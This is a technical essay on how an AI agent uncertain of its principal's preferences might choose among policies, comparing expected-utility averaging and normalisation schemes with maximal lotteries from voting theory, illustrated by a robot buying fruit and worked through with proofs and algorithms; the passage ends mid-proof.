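# Randomised decision rules for an artificial agent that does not know its principal's utility function

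## The problem, and what maximising expected utility says about it

A person who delegates a task to an artificial agent seldom tells it everything they want, so the agent has to act on one or more guesses about their preferences. Decision theorists represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for the person. The agent is therefore uncertain which utility function is the right one. A decision rule specifies how the agent chooses under this uncertainty. Most rules select a single course of action, but a randomised rule can assign a probability to each course of action and let chance decide.

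Philosophers have studied almost the same problem as "moral uncertainty", where a person is unsure which ethical theory is correct. In AI research the usual model is the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as one where a human and an assistant work towards a shared reward whose parameters only the human knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to papers by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. Early examples had about ten possible goals or fewer, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has around 10<sup>400</sup>. The assistant normally keeps a probability for each possible goal, updates it after watching the human act, and aims to maximise expected reward, as the robot does in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

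### A robot goes shopping

The principal is the person the agent acts for. A policy is a plan for what the agent does in every situation. The candidate utility functions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are those the agent thinks the principal may have, and the prior $p_1,\dots,p_n$ gives their probabilities before the agent learns more. Because a policy's outcome also depends on chance, $U_i(\pi)$ denotes the expected value of $u_i$ under policy $\pi$. A lottery $\lambda$ over policies, which game theorists call a "mixed strategy", gives each policy $\pi$ a probability $\lambda(\pi)$.

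A small example from *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has all of these parts. Ann asks a robot to buy her favourite fruit. The robot knows that she likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, each with probability 1/3, and that the other two fruits are worth nothing to her. Its money buys 10 apples, 10 bananas, 10 oranges, or a basket with one of each. It cannot ask her. If utility counts the pieces of fruit that Ann likes, the possibilities look like this:

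| Purchase | Ann likes apples | Ann likes bananas | Ann likes oranges | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| 10 bananas | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10/3 |
| 10 oranges | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| Basket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Ann likes apples, her utilities rank ten apples above the basket and the basket above ten bananas. This ranking is ordinal information, while cardinal information also includes how much better one option is than another. On the standard interpretation, strength of preference is measured by gambles, so utilities of 10 for the apples, 1 for the basket and 0 for the bananas mean that Ann would find the basket exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of ten apples, with ten bananas otherwise.

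The last column applies the standard rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". When the utility function itself is uncertain, the agent has to average twice, over outcomes and over candidates, and Boutilier (2003) accordingly calls the result "expected expected utility":

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i p_i\,U_i(\pi).$$

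Buying ten of any single fruit has an expected utility of 10/3, and buying the basket has an expected utility of 1. The robot therefore buys ten of one fruit, no matter which, and two times in three Ann gets nothing she likes, so the basket can feel like the more considerate purchase. Maximising expected utility can still favour hedging. The robot would buy the basket if it held four of each fruit, though not if it held three.

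### Why a coin adds nothing

Could the robot do better by drawing its purchase at random? Not by this measure. The score of a lottery is

$$V(\lambda)=\sum_i p_i\sum_\pi \lambda(\pi)\,U_i(\pi)=\sum_\pi \lambda(\pi)\,V(\pi)\;\le\;\max_\pi V(\pi).$$

The second equality only swaps the order of the two sums, and the inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A three-way draw between the fruits therefore scores 10/3, the same as apples for certain. The draw does no harm here only because the fruits are tied. If the prior leaned even slightly towards apples, every lottery with some chance of bananas would score less than apples.

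Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. The argument still holds if the exact equality above is weakened to convexity of the value function, meaning that a mixture is never worth more than the matching average of its components. Anyone who thinks a lottery strictly better than all its parts must therefore value lotteries in some non-convex way. Icard notes that the argument also requires that the agent have a prior and that the world not react to how the agent chooses. A player of rock-paper-scissors whose opponent learns the strategy in advance should randomise. An otherwise ideal agent with finite memory should also randomise in some tasks. None of these exceptions applies in the fruit shop, where the robot has a prior and its behaviour does not change Ann's tastes.

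People often choose mixtures. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) considers three explanations: a real preference for mixing, noise, and uncertainty about one's own preferences. Fewer than 15% of observations in Adeney's experiment fitted a real preference for mixing, so the habit is rather weak evidence that a lottery has some value the expected utility formula leaves out.

### The missing unit

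A more serious problem is that the sum depends on how each utility function is scaled. A utility function has no natural zero or unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, gambles included, then so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Changing $b$ adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but changing $a$ for one function can. Suppose we multiply the apple function by 100 and leave the other two alone. Apples now score about 333, the basket 34, and bananas and oranges still 10/3. Apples were tied with bananas and oranges and now win by a wide margin, even though Ann's preferences under each hypothesis haven't changed. Boutilier pointed out this sensitivity in 2003, for agents that make decisions on a user's behalf.

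The problem gets worse when a utility function itself produces large numbers. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that gives a very small probability to a theory that multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. Unless someone rescales that theory, it determines every choice about population size, however unlikely the agent thinks the theory is.

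Much current work takes the units as given. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, assume a reward between 0 and 1, let the human's preference change from round to round, and add up the rewards. The bounds prevent any one preference from producing enormous numbers. But adding the rewards also assumes that half a unit under one round's preference is worth the same as half a unit under another's, and the bounds don't establish that.

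To justify such a sum, one can put all candidates on a common scale by a fixed recipe, a normalisation. The one Armstrong finds most appealing is mean-max. Divide each candidate utility function by the gap between the best policy and the average policy:

$$\hat u_i=\frac{u_i}{\max_\pi U_i(\pi)-\operatorname{mean}_\pi U_i(\pi)}.$$

This normalisation is based on the idea that an agent's job is to move the world from the outcome of a random policy to the outcome of the best one, and that this distance should count equally for every candidate utility function. In the fruit example, the apple function takes the values 10, 0, 0 and 1, so its mean is 2.75 and the gap between its maximum and its mean is 7.25. Multiplying the function by 100 also multiplies the gap by 100, so dividing by the gap cancels the change in scale.

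Mean-max assumes that "a random policy" has a definite meaning. Suppose a second stall sells the same ten apples at the same price. Nothing of substance has changed, but a random purchase is now more often apples. The gap for the apple function shrinks to 5.8 while the gaps for the other two widen to 7.8. After normalisation, apples score 0.57 against 0.43 for bananas, so adding the stall means the robot should now buy apples.

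Min-max normalisation uses the gap between the best policy and the worst, which the second stall does not change. Armstrong calls it the dumbest of the methods he compares but finds that it has the best formal properties. Unlike normalising by variance, it is also unaffected by adding detail that is irrelevant to every candidate utility function. It assumes that the gap is equally large under every candidate. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the gap as the most that a holder of the utility function would pay to take control away from an enemy trying to minimise it. It is unclear why an enemy who doesn't exist should set the scale.

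Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give a case where that assumption goes badly wrong. Someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a view that absolutely forbids lying. Min-max makes a lie on the second view as bad as those ten billion lives on the first. So this person may not lie to a murderer at the door to save their family, even if their credence in the second view is only 0.000001%. They tentatively prefer variance, the method that Armstrong faults for its sensitivity to irrelevant detail. They also show that any such method, if reapplied to each set of options, can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A.

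Repairs tend to create new problems. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) keeps mean-max but replaces the random policy with a random dictator, who draws one candidate according to the prior and follows its best policy. Duplicate stalls then no longer affect the result, but a likely candidate's probability is counted twice. If the prior is 80% apples and 10% each for bananas and oranges, the random dictator gives the apple function 8 out of 10, a gap of 2, and the banana function 1 out of 10, a gap of 9. Dividing by those gaps turns an 8-to-1 advantage in probability into a 36-to-1 advantage in weight.

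The fruit example avoids these problems. With one stall and equal probabilities, the three candidate utility functions are identical except for which fruit is which, and Armstrong notes that in cases of exact symmetry, every method that normalises each function separately gives the same recommendation. Real cases are rarely this symmetric. A more practical fix, suggested to Armstrong by a commenter, is to scale the candidates so that one dollar is worth the same on each. This suits a shopping robot quite well but fails for candidates on which money hardly matters.

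### The case for averaging all the same

The best argument for the rule is that uncertainty about values should be treated like any other uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, observe that nobody uses one decision theory for doubts about biology and another for doubts about the thousandth digit of π. They describe someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense, but cannot tell whether they are unsure what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be odd if the right decision depended on the answer. The argument is even stronger for the robot, because whether Ann likes apples is an empirical fact about her.

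Averaging also handles stakes sensibly. In another of their cases, a doctor has a patient with one of two equally likely conditions. Each of two drugs cures one condition and kills in the other, while a third almost completely cures either. The doctor should obviously give the third drug, even though it is never the best one for the patient's actual condition. An agent that acts on its most probable hypothesis will miss such options, and its choice will depend on how finely it divides its hypotheses. It will act on a view with 60% probability over a rival with 40%, but switch to the rival if the first view is divided into two versions with 30% each. Averaging gives the same answer whether or not the view is divided.

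A theorem supports weighted sums from another direction. Call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every candidate and better on one. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post that restates a result of Armstrong's, shows that if the agent can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum $\sum_i c_i U_i$ with non-negative weights. The basket shows what goes wrong otherwise. No weights, whatever the units, make it the best purchase, since it scores $c_1+c_2+c_3$ and the best single fruit scores ten times the largest of the three. And indeed a random draw between the fruits gives an expected 10/3 on every candidate, where the basket gives 1. (The coin is doing work here, in an argument for a rule that never needs one.)

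The theorem does not determine the weights, and a commenter on the post objected that a procedure with Pareto-optimal results may need different weights for different menus. MacAskill and Ord acknowledge the scale problem. They defend averaging where amounts of value are comparable across theories and say it does not apply elsewhere. This restriction seems right. If the robot has good grounds for a common scale, it should average, and any argument for doing something else has to start from doubt about the scale or from a different aim.

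### Candidates as voters

An agent without a common scale is in a familiar position. Election officials don't know how strongly one voter's preferences compare with another's either, and voting theory has a large stock of rules for that situation. To borrow them, *Maximal lotteries for value learning* treats each candidate utility function as a voter, its prior probability as its share of the vote, and the policies as the options on the ballot. (In elections the word "candidate" belongs to the options; here it stays with the utility functions.)

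The correspondence is mathematically exact. *Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) defines a voting system as a function that takes a probability distribution over utility functions and returns a probability distribution over options. The definition doesn't mention people, so a theorem about all such functions applies to Ann's robot as well as to a town council. Garrabrant treats the usual restriction that voters submit only a ranking as an extra assumption, not as part of what voting is. Without that restriction, maximising expected utility is also a voting system, in which voters score the options and the highest weighted total wins. If voters submit only rankings, the fruit shop case looks quite different. The banana and orange functions both prefer the basket to ten apples, so the basket wins by two thirds to one third. It beats bananas and oranges by the same margin, and would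 beat even a thousand apples by that margin.

The analogy requires each voter's weight to be the same on every question. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) relaxes this requirement for a firefighting robot that can predict the consequences of some actions better than others, and so gives a consequentialist theory less weight on the actions it predicts badly. Many rules for combining the theories then violate the weak Pareto principle, because the combined ranking can place one action below another even when every theory ranks it higher.

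The analogy with voting does not extend to the reasons for preferring a rule. Voters have claims on one another, so a town that always sides with the same 51% wrongs the rest. Ann, however, has only one utility function, and the other candidates are mistakes about her. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Dishonest ballots are mostly not a concern either, because the robot fills in all the ballots itself. Strength of preference may even be easier to compare between candidates than between people, because all the candidates describe the same woman eating fruit. Fairness matters again when the principal is a group. Szabo and Modgil use the credence in a theory to represent the share of people who endorse it, so some of the voters then stand for real people.

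### When a lottery can be worth having

Three considerations lead away from averaging, and each of them can make a lottery better than any single policy.

The robot may trust only rankings, because watching Ann shop shows which of two things she prefers more readily than how much more she prefers it. If no normalisation is defensible, rankings and the prior are all the robot has. It can still compare options two at a time by majority, choosing the one that Ann more probably prefers under the prior. These comparisons sometimes form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Even then, there is always a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats in expected margin.

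A candidate utility function's influence on the agent's choices may need to be proportional to its probability. If the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that Ann prefers apples and a 49% chance that she prefers bananas, with equal stakes, maximising expected utility selects apples every time, and the 49% has no effect. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. They favour proportional chances voting, where an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. Random dictatorship, which draws one candidate utility function and takes its favourite option, is based on the same idea. This reason for randomising is weaker for a single principal than for a group, since nobody is wronged when an incorrect guess about Ann has no influence.

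Or the worst case may matter more than the average, perhaps because the agent has little confidence in its prior. The agent can then score each purchase by its lowest expected utility across the candidate utility functions. Any single fruit scores 0 and the basket scores 1, but an equal draw between the three fruits scores 10/3, because that is its expected value whichever fruit Ann likes. Icard's argument does not apply to this measure, because the measure is not convex. The same is true of minimax regret, which scores a policy by its largest loss compared with the best policy for each candidate. But the draw guarantees only an expected value. Ann still gets nothing she likes two times in three, as she did when the robot bought apples.

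## How a maximal lottery is defined and computed

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* introduces the rule as a contest between two robots. Bob, the robot that shops for Ann, imagines a rival called Carl in a world identical to his own, except that Carl may follow a different policy. Each robot chooses and follows a policy. The robot whose outcome is better by Ann's utility function wins, and ties are broken at random. Bob should play the equilibrium strategy of this game, which is a lottery over policies that gives Carl at most an even chance of winning, whatever Carl does.

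Carl is imaginary, and Ann gains nothing from his defeat. He lets Bob compare purchases without choosing units for utility. Who wins depends only on which outcome Ann prefers, so multiplying the apple function by 100 has no effect. If Bob buys the basket and Carl buys ten of any one fruit, Bob wins with probability 2/3, which equals the basket's majority in the vote over candidate utility functions.

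The idea is much older than the post. Germain Kreweras published it in 1965 as a way to combine voters' preferences. Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984, studied it in more detail and called the result a maximal lottery. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it. Felsenthal and Machover called it the "game theory procedure" in 1992, and Rivest and Shen called it the "game theory method" in 2010. In machine learning, Dudík and colleagues called it the "von Neumann winner" in 2015, in work on algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons.

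Brandt (2022), in the slides for a talk called *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, adds "Nash averaging" to the list, a 2018 method for comparing AI systems. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, are more careful about equating it with maximal lotteries. Both methods solve a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but Nash averaging can take its payoffs from scores on different tasks, while maximal lotteries need only rankings. The difference matters for Ann's robot because using scores would bring back the problem of units.

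### The margin matrix

To compute anything, Bob first needs every pairwise comparison. The margin of option $a$ over option $b$ is the probability that Ann prefers $a$ minus the probability that she prefers $b$:

$$M(a,b)=\sum_{i:\,u_i(a)>u_i(b)}p_i\;-\sum_{i:\,u_i(b)>u_i(a)}p_i.$$

A candidate utility function that is indifferent between the two options adds nothing to either sum. Margins lie between −1 and 1, and together they form the margin matrix $M$. For the fruit shop it looks like this, with each entry giving the margin of the row over the column:

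| | Apples | Bananas | Oranges | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 10 bananas | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 10 oranges | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Basket | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Apples tie with bananas because one candidate prefers apples, one prefers bananas and the third cares for neither. The basket's majority over each fruit becomes a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. (In this shop every purchase has a certain outcome. Where chance affects the outcome, one must also decide whether to compare expected utilities or the outcomes that actually occur, and the post compares actual outcomes.)

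If a coin decides ties, option $a$ beats option $b$ with probability $(1+M(a,b))/2$, so a margin of 1/3 corresponds to Bob's 2/3 chance. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026), among others, uses winning shares instead of margins as the payoffs, so an even contest is worth 1/2 rather than 0. The equilibrium lotteries are the same.

Swapping $a$ and $b$ swaps the two sums in the definition, so $M(b,a)=-M(a,b)$, and an option's margin over itself is zero. The matrix $M$ is therefore skew-symmetric. This property reflects that Bob and Carl have the same options and that whatever one wins, the other loses.

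The step from options to lotteries is an average. If Bob draws an option from a lottery $p$ and Carl independently draws one from a lottery $q$, Bob's expected margin is

$$p^{\mathsf T}Mq=\sum_a\sum_b p_a\,M(a,b)\,q_b.$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if $p^{\mathsf T}Mq\ge 0$ for every lottery $q$. Checking this inequality against each single option is enough, because the margin of $p$ against a lottery is a weighted average of its margins against the options in that lottery.

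In the fruit shop the answer is immediate. The basket has a positive margin over each other purchase, which makes it a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied elections in the 18th century. Let $c$ be any Condorcet winner. A lottery $p$ that sometimes picks something else has an expected margin against $c$ of

$$-\sum_{a\ne c}p_a\,M(c,a),$$

which is negative. So the only maximal lottery gives $c$ probability 1. Bob buys the basket with certainty, however odd a purchase that may seem when ten apples cost the same.

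The matrix leaves out much about Ann. For example, the rows for apples, bananas and oranges are identical, even though the apple function ranks apples highest and bananas lowest. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes more generally that options can be equivalent in the margin matrix without being near-copies of each other in anyone's preferences. Two priors that produce the same margins have the same maximal lotteries, even if they differ in other ways.

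### Three options in a circle

So far no lottery has been needed. The rule starts to randomise when the comparisons form a circle. Suppose there are three options $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the robot has three candidate utility functions with these rankings:

| Probability | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | $x$ over $y$ over $z$ |
| 0.35 | $z$ over $x$ over $y$ |
| 0.25 | $y$ over $z$ over $x$ |

The candidates with probabilities 0.40 and 0.35 prefer $x$ to $y$, so $x$ beats $y$ by 0.75 to 0.25, a margin of 0.5. $y$ beats $z$ by 0.65 to 0.35, a margin of 0.3, and $z$ beats $x$ by 0.60 to 0.40, a margin of 0.2. Each candidate's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Whatever single option Bob chooses, Carl can choose another that Ann probably prefers.

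Cycles seem to be uncommon in human elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies that reached that conclusion, along with simulations of 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial model common in political science. In the simulations, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and in 59% with fifty. The second figure is more relevant here, since an agent usually has far more than three policies. But these results are about electorates, and there is little reason to expect a robot's guesses about one person to be distributed the same way.

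### Why a solution always exists

Each option in the cycle loses to another. The worst margin is −0.2 for $x$, −0.3 for $z$ and −0.5 for $y$, so the best that Bob can guarantee with a single option is −0.2. By the same reasoning, Carl can't keep Bob's margin below 0.2 if Carl commits to a single option first. Where the outcome falls between −0.2 and 0.2 depends on who moves first.

Lotteries close the gap. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any zero-sum game with finitely many options, the most one player can guarantee with a lottery equals the least to which the other can restrict that player:

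$$\max_p\min_q\,p^{\mathsf T}Mq=\min_q\max_p\,p^{\mathsf T}Mq.$$

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number, $v$, is the value of the game. In a margin game it has to be zero. Brandt's slides give the derivation in a few steps. Because $M$ is skew-symmetric, $p^{\mathsf T}Mq=-q^{\mathsf T}Mp$, and therefore

$$v=\min_q\max_p\left(-q^{\mathsf T}Mp\right)=-\max_q\min_p\,q^{\mathsf T}Mp=-v.$$

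The last step holds because $\max_q\min_p q^{\mathsf T}Mp$ is the quantity that defined $v$, with the letters for the two lotteries exchanged. Hence $v=-v$, so $v=0$. Bob therefore has a lottery whose expected margin is at least zero whatever Carl does, and such a lottery is maximal by definition. This shows that a maximal lottery always exists, even when every single option loses to some other option.

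### The linear program

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which both the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. To find a maximal lottery, Bob solves this one:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_a p_a\,M(a,b)\ge v\quad\text{for every option } b,\\
& \textstyle\sum_a p_a=1,\qquad p_a\ge 0\quad\text{for every option } a.
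\end{aligned}$$

Each constraint in the second line compares Bob's lottery with one option that Carl might pick. Since the largest possible $v$ is zero, Bob could also fix $v=0$ and look for any lottery that meets the constraints.

For the cycle they are

$$\begin{aligned}
-0.5\,p_y+0.2\,p_z&\ge 0 &&\text{(against } x),\\
0.5\,p_x-0.3\,p_z&\ge 0 &&\text{(against } y),\\
-0.2\,p_x+0.3\,p_y&\ge 0 &&\text{(against } z).
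\end{aligned}$$

One can solve these three inequalities by hand because, at equilibrium, every option with positive probability earns exactly the value of the game, which is zero. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) also uses this fact. No option can have probability zero here. If Bob never picked $z$, for example, he would have to pick $x$ every time, because $x$ beats $y$, and he would then lose to $z$. All three inequalities therefore hold with equality. The first gives $p_z=2.5\,p_y$ and the third gives $p_x=1.5\,p_y$. The probabilities add up to 1, so $5\,p_y=1$, and the maximal lottery is $x$ with probability 0.3, $y$ with 0.2 and $z$ with 0.5.

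Checking it takes three sums, one for each option Carl might choose:

| Carl's option | From $x$ | From $y$ | From $z$ | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0 |
| $y$ | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 | 0 |
| $z$ | 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here $z$ gets the highest probability because the margin of $x$ over $y$ is the largest, even though the most probable candidate ranks $x$ first. If the robot moves 0.05 of its probability from the ranking "$x$ over $y$ over $z$" to "$y$ over $x$ over $z$", the margin of $x$ over $y$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the other margins stay the same. This change counts against $x$, yet the probability of $x$ in the lottery rises from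 0.30 to 0.33. When $x$ beats $y$ by less, $x$ is a less tempting choice for Carl, so Bob has less need of $z$ as a defence against it. That makes sense in a game against a rival, but it is harder to defend as a response to evidence about Ann.

This version of the rule uses the sizes of the margins. Brandl and colleagues note that Kreweras's original version used only their signs, counting every win as 1 and every loss as −1, and that Fishburn allowed either treatment. With signs alone, the cycle above becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and each option gets probability 1/3. That seems wasteful for a robot with a prior, because a comparison it is 51% sure of would count as much as one it is 99% sure of.

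Computers solve linear programs in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the matrix. Lanctot and colleagues compare maximal lotteries with the Kemeny-Young rule, which is much slower in its direct form because it tries every possible ordering of the options. With twenty options, there are about 2.4 billion billion orderings, while the margin matrix has 400 entries.

### Ties

A maximal lottery need not be unique. Without the basket, every margin among the three remaining purchases is zero, so every lottery over them is maximal, including ten apples for certain. The rule then permits any choice among them, as does maximising expected utility in the same shop.

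Brandl and colleagues show that cases with more than one maximal lottery are negligible, in the sense that a tiny change in the voters' shares is enough to remove the tie. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in 1997 that an election has only one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between two options. A robot's prior satisfies this condition if it consists of, say, 101 equally probable strict rankings. The condition isn't necessary. The probabilities in the cycle are equivalent to 8, 7 and 5 voters out of 20, an even number, but the equations have only one solution.

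The choice can change abruptly at a tie. If only apples and bananas are for sale, the robot always buys bananas when its probability that the principal prefers apples is slightly below one half, and always buys apples when that probability is slightly above one half.

### Very many policies, or infinitely many

A maximal lottery can be computed in time polynomial in the number of options, but that number grows very quickly when the options are policies. A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent might face, so an agent with four possible actions in each of ten situations has $4^{10}$ policies, more than a million. The margin matrix then has about a trillion entries, and writing it down is a bigger obstacle than solving the linear program.

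The lottery itself may still include only a few options. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with up to 30 options and several models of preferences, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves a stronger result for approximate solutions. For any tolerable expected loss, some lottery stays within that loss against every option while using a limited number of options, and the limit does not depend on the total number. This makes margin games easier than zero-sum games in general, where the number of options needed can grow with the logarithm of the total. However, the robot can know that such a lottery exists without knowing which policies belong in it.

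With infinitely many options there may be no maximal lottery, and Brandl and colleagues define the rule only for finite sets. Suppose Ann certainly prefers more apples to fewer, and the shop sells any whole number of them for the same price. Whatever lottery Bob uses, Carl can buy a number so large that Bob's draw will almost certainly fall below it. No purchase maximises expected utility here either, but if Ann's utility levels off as the number of apples grows, a million apples might be almost as good as possible. By contrast, no lottery is even nearly maximal, because every lottery can lose to Carl's choice by a margin as close to −1 as one likes.

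A cap on the number of apples would solve that case, but caps don't work for all infinite sets of policies. The usual extensions of the minimax theorem assume that payoffs change continuously, and a margin jumps where one policy overtakes another. The safest course is to give the robot a finite list of policies, for instance by rounding quantities to the nearest gram.

### Reaching the lottery by repeated play

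Bob can also find the lottery by playing against Carl many times and learning from the results. The oldest such method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player chooses the option with the highest expected margin against the opponent's choices so far. If both robots do this in the cycle, starting with $x$, the best reply is $z$ until $z$ has come up three times. Then $y$, which beats $z$, becomes the better choice, and two rounds later $x$ does as well as $y$. The robots keep cycling through the options, but the proportions of rounds in which they choose $x$, $y$ and $z$ converge to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

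Multiplicative weights, a later method, avoids such sudden switches. It keeps a weight for every option and multiplies that weight in each round by a factor that increases with how well the option does against the current mixture. Here too, the average over rounds approaches equilibrium. Developers now train language models with related methods.

Brandl and Brandt (2021), in the paper that shares its title with Brandt's talk, describe a process that needs even less computation. It uses an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. For Ann's robot, with candidate utility functions in place of voters, one round works like this:

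1. Draw one candidate utility function from the prior and two balls from the urn.
2. The option that this candidate prefers is the winner of the round. Relabel the losing ball with the winner's label and put both balls back.
3. Occasionally, with a small probability $r$ called the mutation rate, skip the comparison. Draw a single ball instead and give it a label at random.

Nobody writes down a margin matrix or even a full ranking. To see why the urn still finds a maximal lottery, let $p_a$ be the share of balls with label $a$ and let $d$ be the number of options. In a large urn, this share changes on average at a rate proportional to

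$$2(1-r)\,p_a\sum_b M(a,b)\,p_b+r\left(\tfrac1d-p_a\right).$$

The sum is the expected margin of $a$ against a ball drawn from the urn. A label's share therefore tends to grow if it beats the current mixture and shrink if it loses to it, while the second term pulls the urn weakly towards equal shares. If $r$ is tiny, these changes can balance only where every surviving label has an expected margin close to zero, as at a maximal lottery. In the cycle, too many $x$ balls help $z$ to grow, which then helps $y$ to grow, which in turn helps $x$ to grow again.

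Without mutations ($r=0$), an idealised urn with infinitely many balls can circle the maximal lottery forever without approaching it. In a finite urn, chance eventually removes every label but one, because a lost label cannot return. The same problem arises in population biology, in models where individuals of competing species replace one another. Allesina and Levine simulated 25,000 individuals in 2011 and saw the species fluctuate around the equilibrium, but Brandl and Brandt point out that all species except one would eventually die out.

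Their theorem covers the urn with mutations. If the mutation rate $r$ is small enough, and the urn is then large enough for that $r$, the urn's contents are as close as desired to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds, whatever the urn contained at the start. The probability that a run fails to achieve this falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The urn has to be large when mutations are rare because a single label would otherwise fill it most of the time. The winners of the rounds follow nearly the same distribution as the urn's contents, so the robot could carry out each round's winner.

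If one adds a new ball for the winner and leaves the loser's ball unchanged, the contents of the urn never stabilise unless there is a Condorcet winner.

Brandl and Brandt ran three simulations:

| Preferences | Maximal lottery | Balls | Mutation rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, one a Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner with probability 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Three options in a symmetric cycle | 1/3 each | 5,000 | 0.04 | 500,000 |
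| Four options, three of them in an uneven cycle | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 10,000,000 |

With a Condorcet winner, the urn settled quickly. From round 177 onwards, at least 45 of the 50 balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds, and only 160 of the 900 voters had been consulted by then. Brandl and Brandt calculated that, with a mutation rate of 1/60, 70 balls are enough to keep at least 90% of the balls on the winner in at least 90% of rounds over the long run. In the symmetric cycle, they started the urn with all 5,000 balls on one option. It moved towards equal shares and then stayed near them most of the time, while the average over all rounds converged. They give no comparable bound for cycles, but the urn sizes they chose for the simulations suggest that cycles need far more balls.

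For three options, the few lines of algebra above are easier than running half a million rounds. Brandl and Brandt designed the urn for groups of people, who may not want to hand their full rankings to a central authority. A robot that holds all the rankings itself gains little from that privacy. The urn might still help the robot because each round needs only one comparison by one candidate utility function, so it can begin without working out a trillion margins. The process also copes with a changing prior. If Bob learns halfway through that Ann probably dislikes bananas, he draws the candidates from the new probabilities and leaves the urn as it is, and its contents drift towards the new maximal lottery. Until they reach it, he may make some purchases that are worse than another available one on every candidate utility function.

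## The axioms that single out maximal lotteries

Many rules turn a prior over rankings into a choice, and beating an imaginary robot is not in itself a reason to prefer one of them. Voting theorists compare rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule should satisfy in every election. Maximal lotteries do unusually well by this standard, because they are the only rule that satisfies two particular axioms and a few background conditions. But theorists wrote these axioms for electorates, and the reasons for some of them no longer apply when the voters are guesses about how Ann ranks the options.

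Below, $R$ is a prior over rankings of the options, and $f(R)$ is the set of lotteries that a rule permits under $R$. This set has more than one member only when there is a tie.

### Condorcet consistency and population consistency

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists:

$$M(c,a)>0\ \text{ for every } a\neq c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(R)=\{c\}.$$

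For Ann's robot, this means following a policy if it is more likely to be better for her than worse when compared with each other policy. Maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom because every other lottery has a negative expected margin against $c$, as in the fruit shop.

Population consistency is about two priors. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether Ann is shopping for herself or for her mother, and has a separate prior for each case. If the same lottery is right in both cases, the robot shouldn't need to find out which case it is in. Formally, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

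$$f(R')\cap f(R'')\subseteq f\big(\lambda R'+(1-\lambda)R''\big).$$

The proof for maximal lotteries takes one line. Mixing two priors mixes their margin matrices $M'$ and $M''$ in the same proportions, so if $p$ is maximal under both, then for every lottery $q$

$$p^{\mathsf T}\big(\lambda M'+(1-\lambda)M''\big)q=\lambda\,p^{\mathsf T}M'q+(1-\lambda)\,p^{\mathsf T}M''q\ \ge 0.$$

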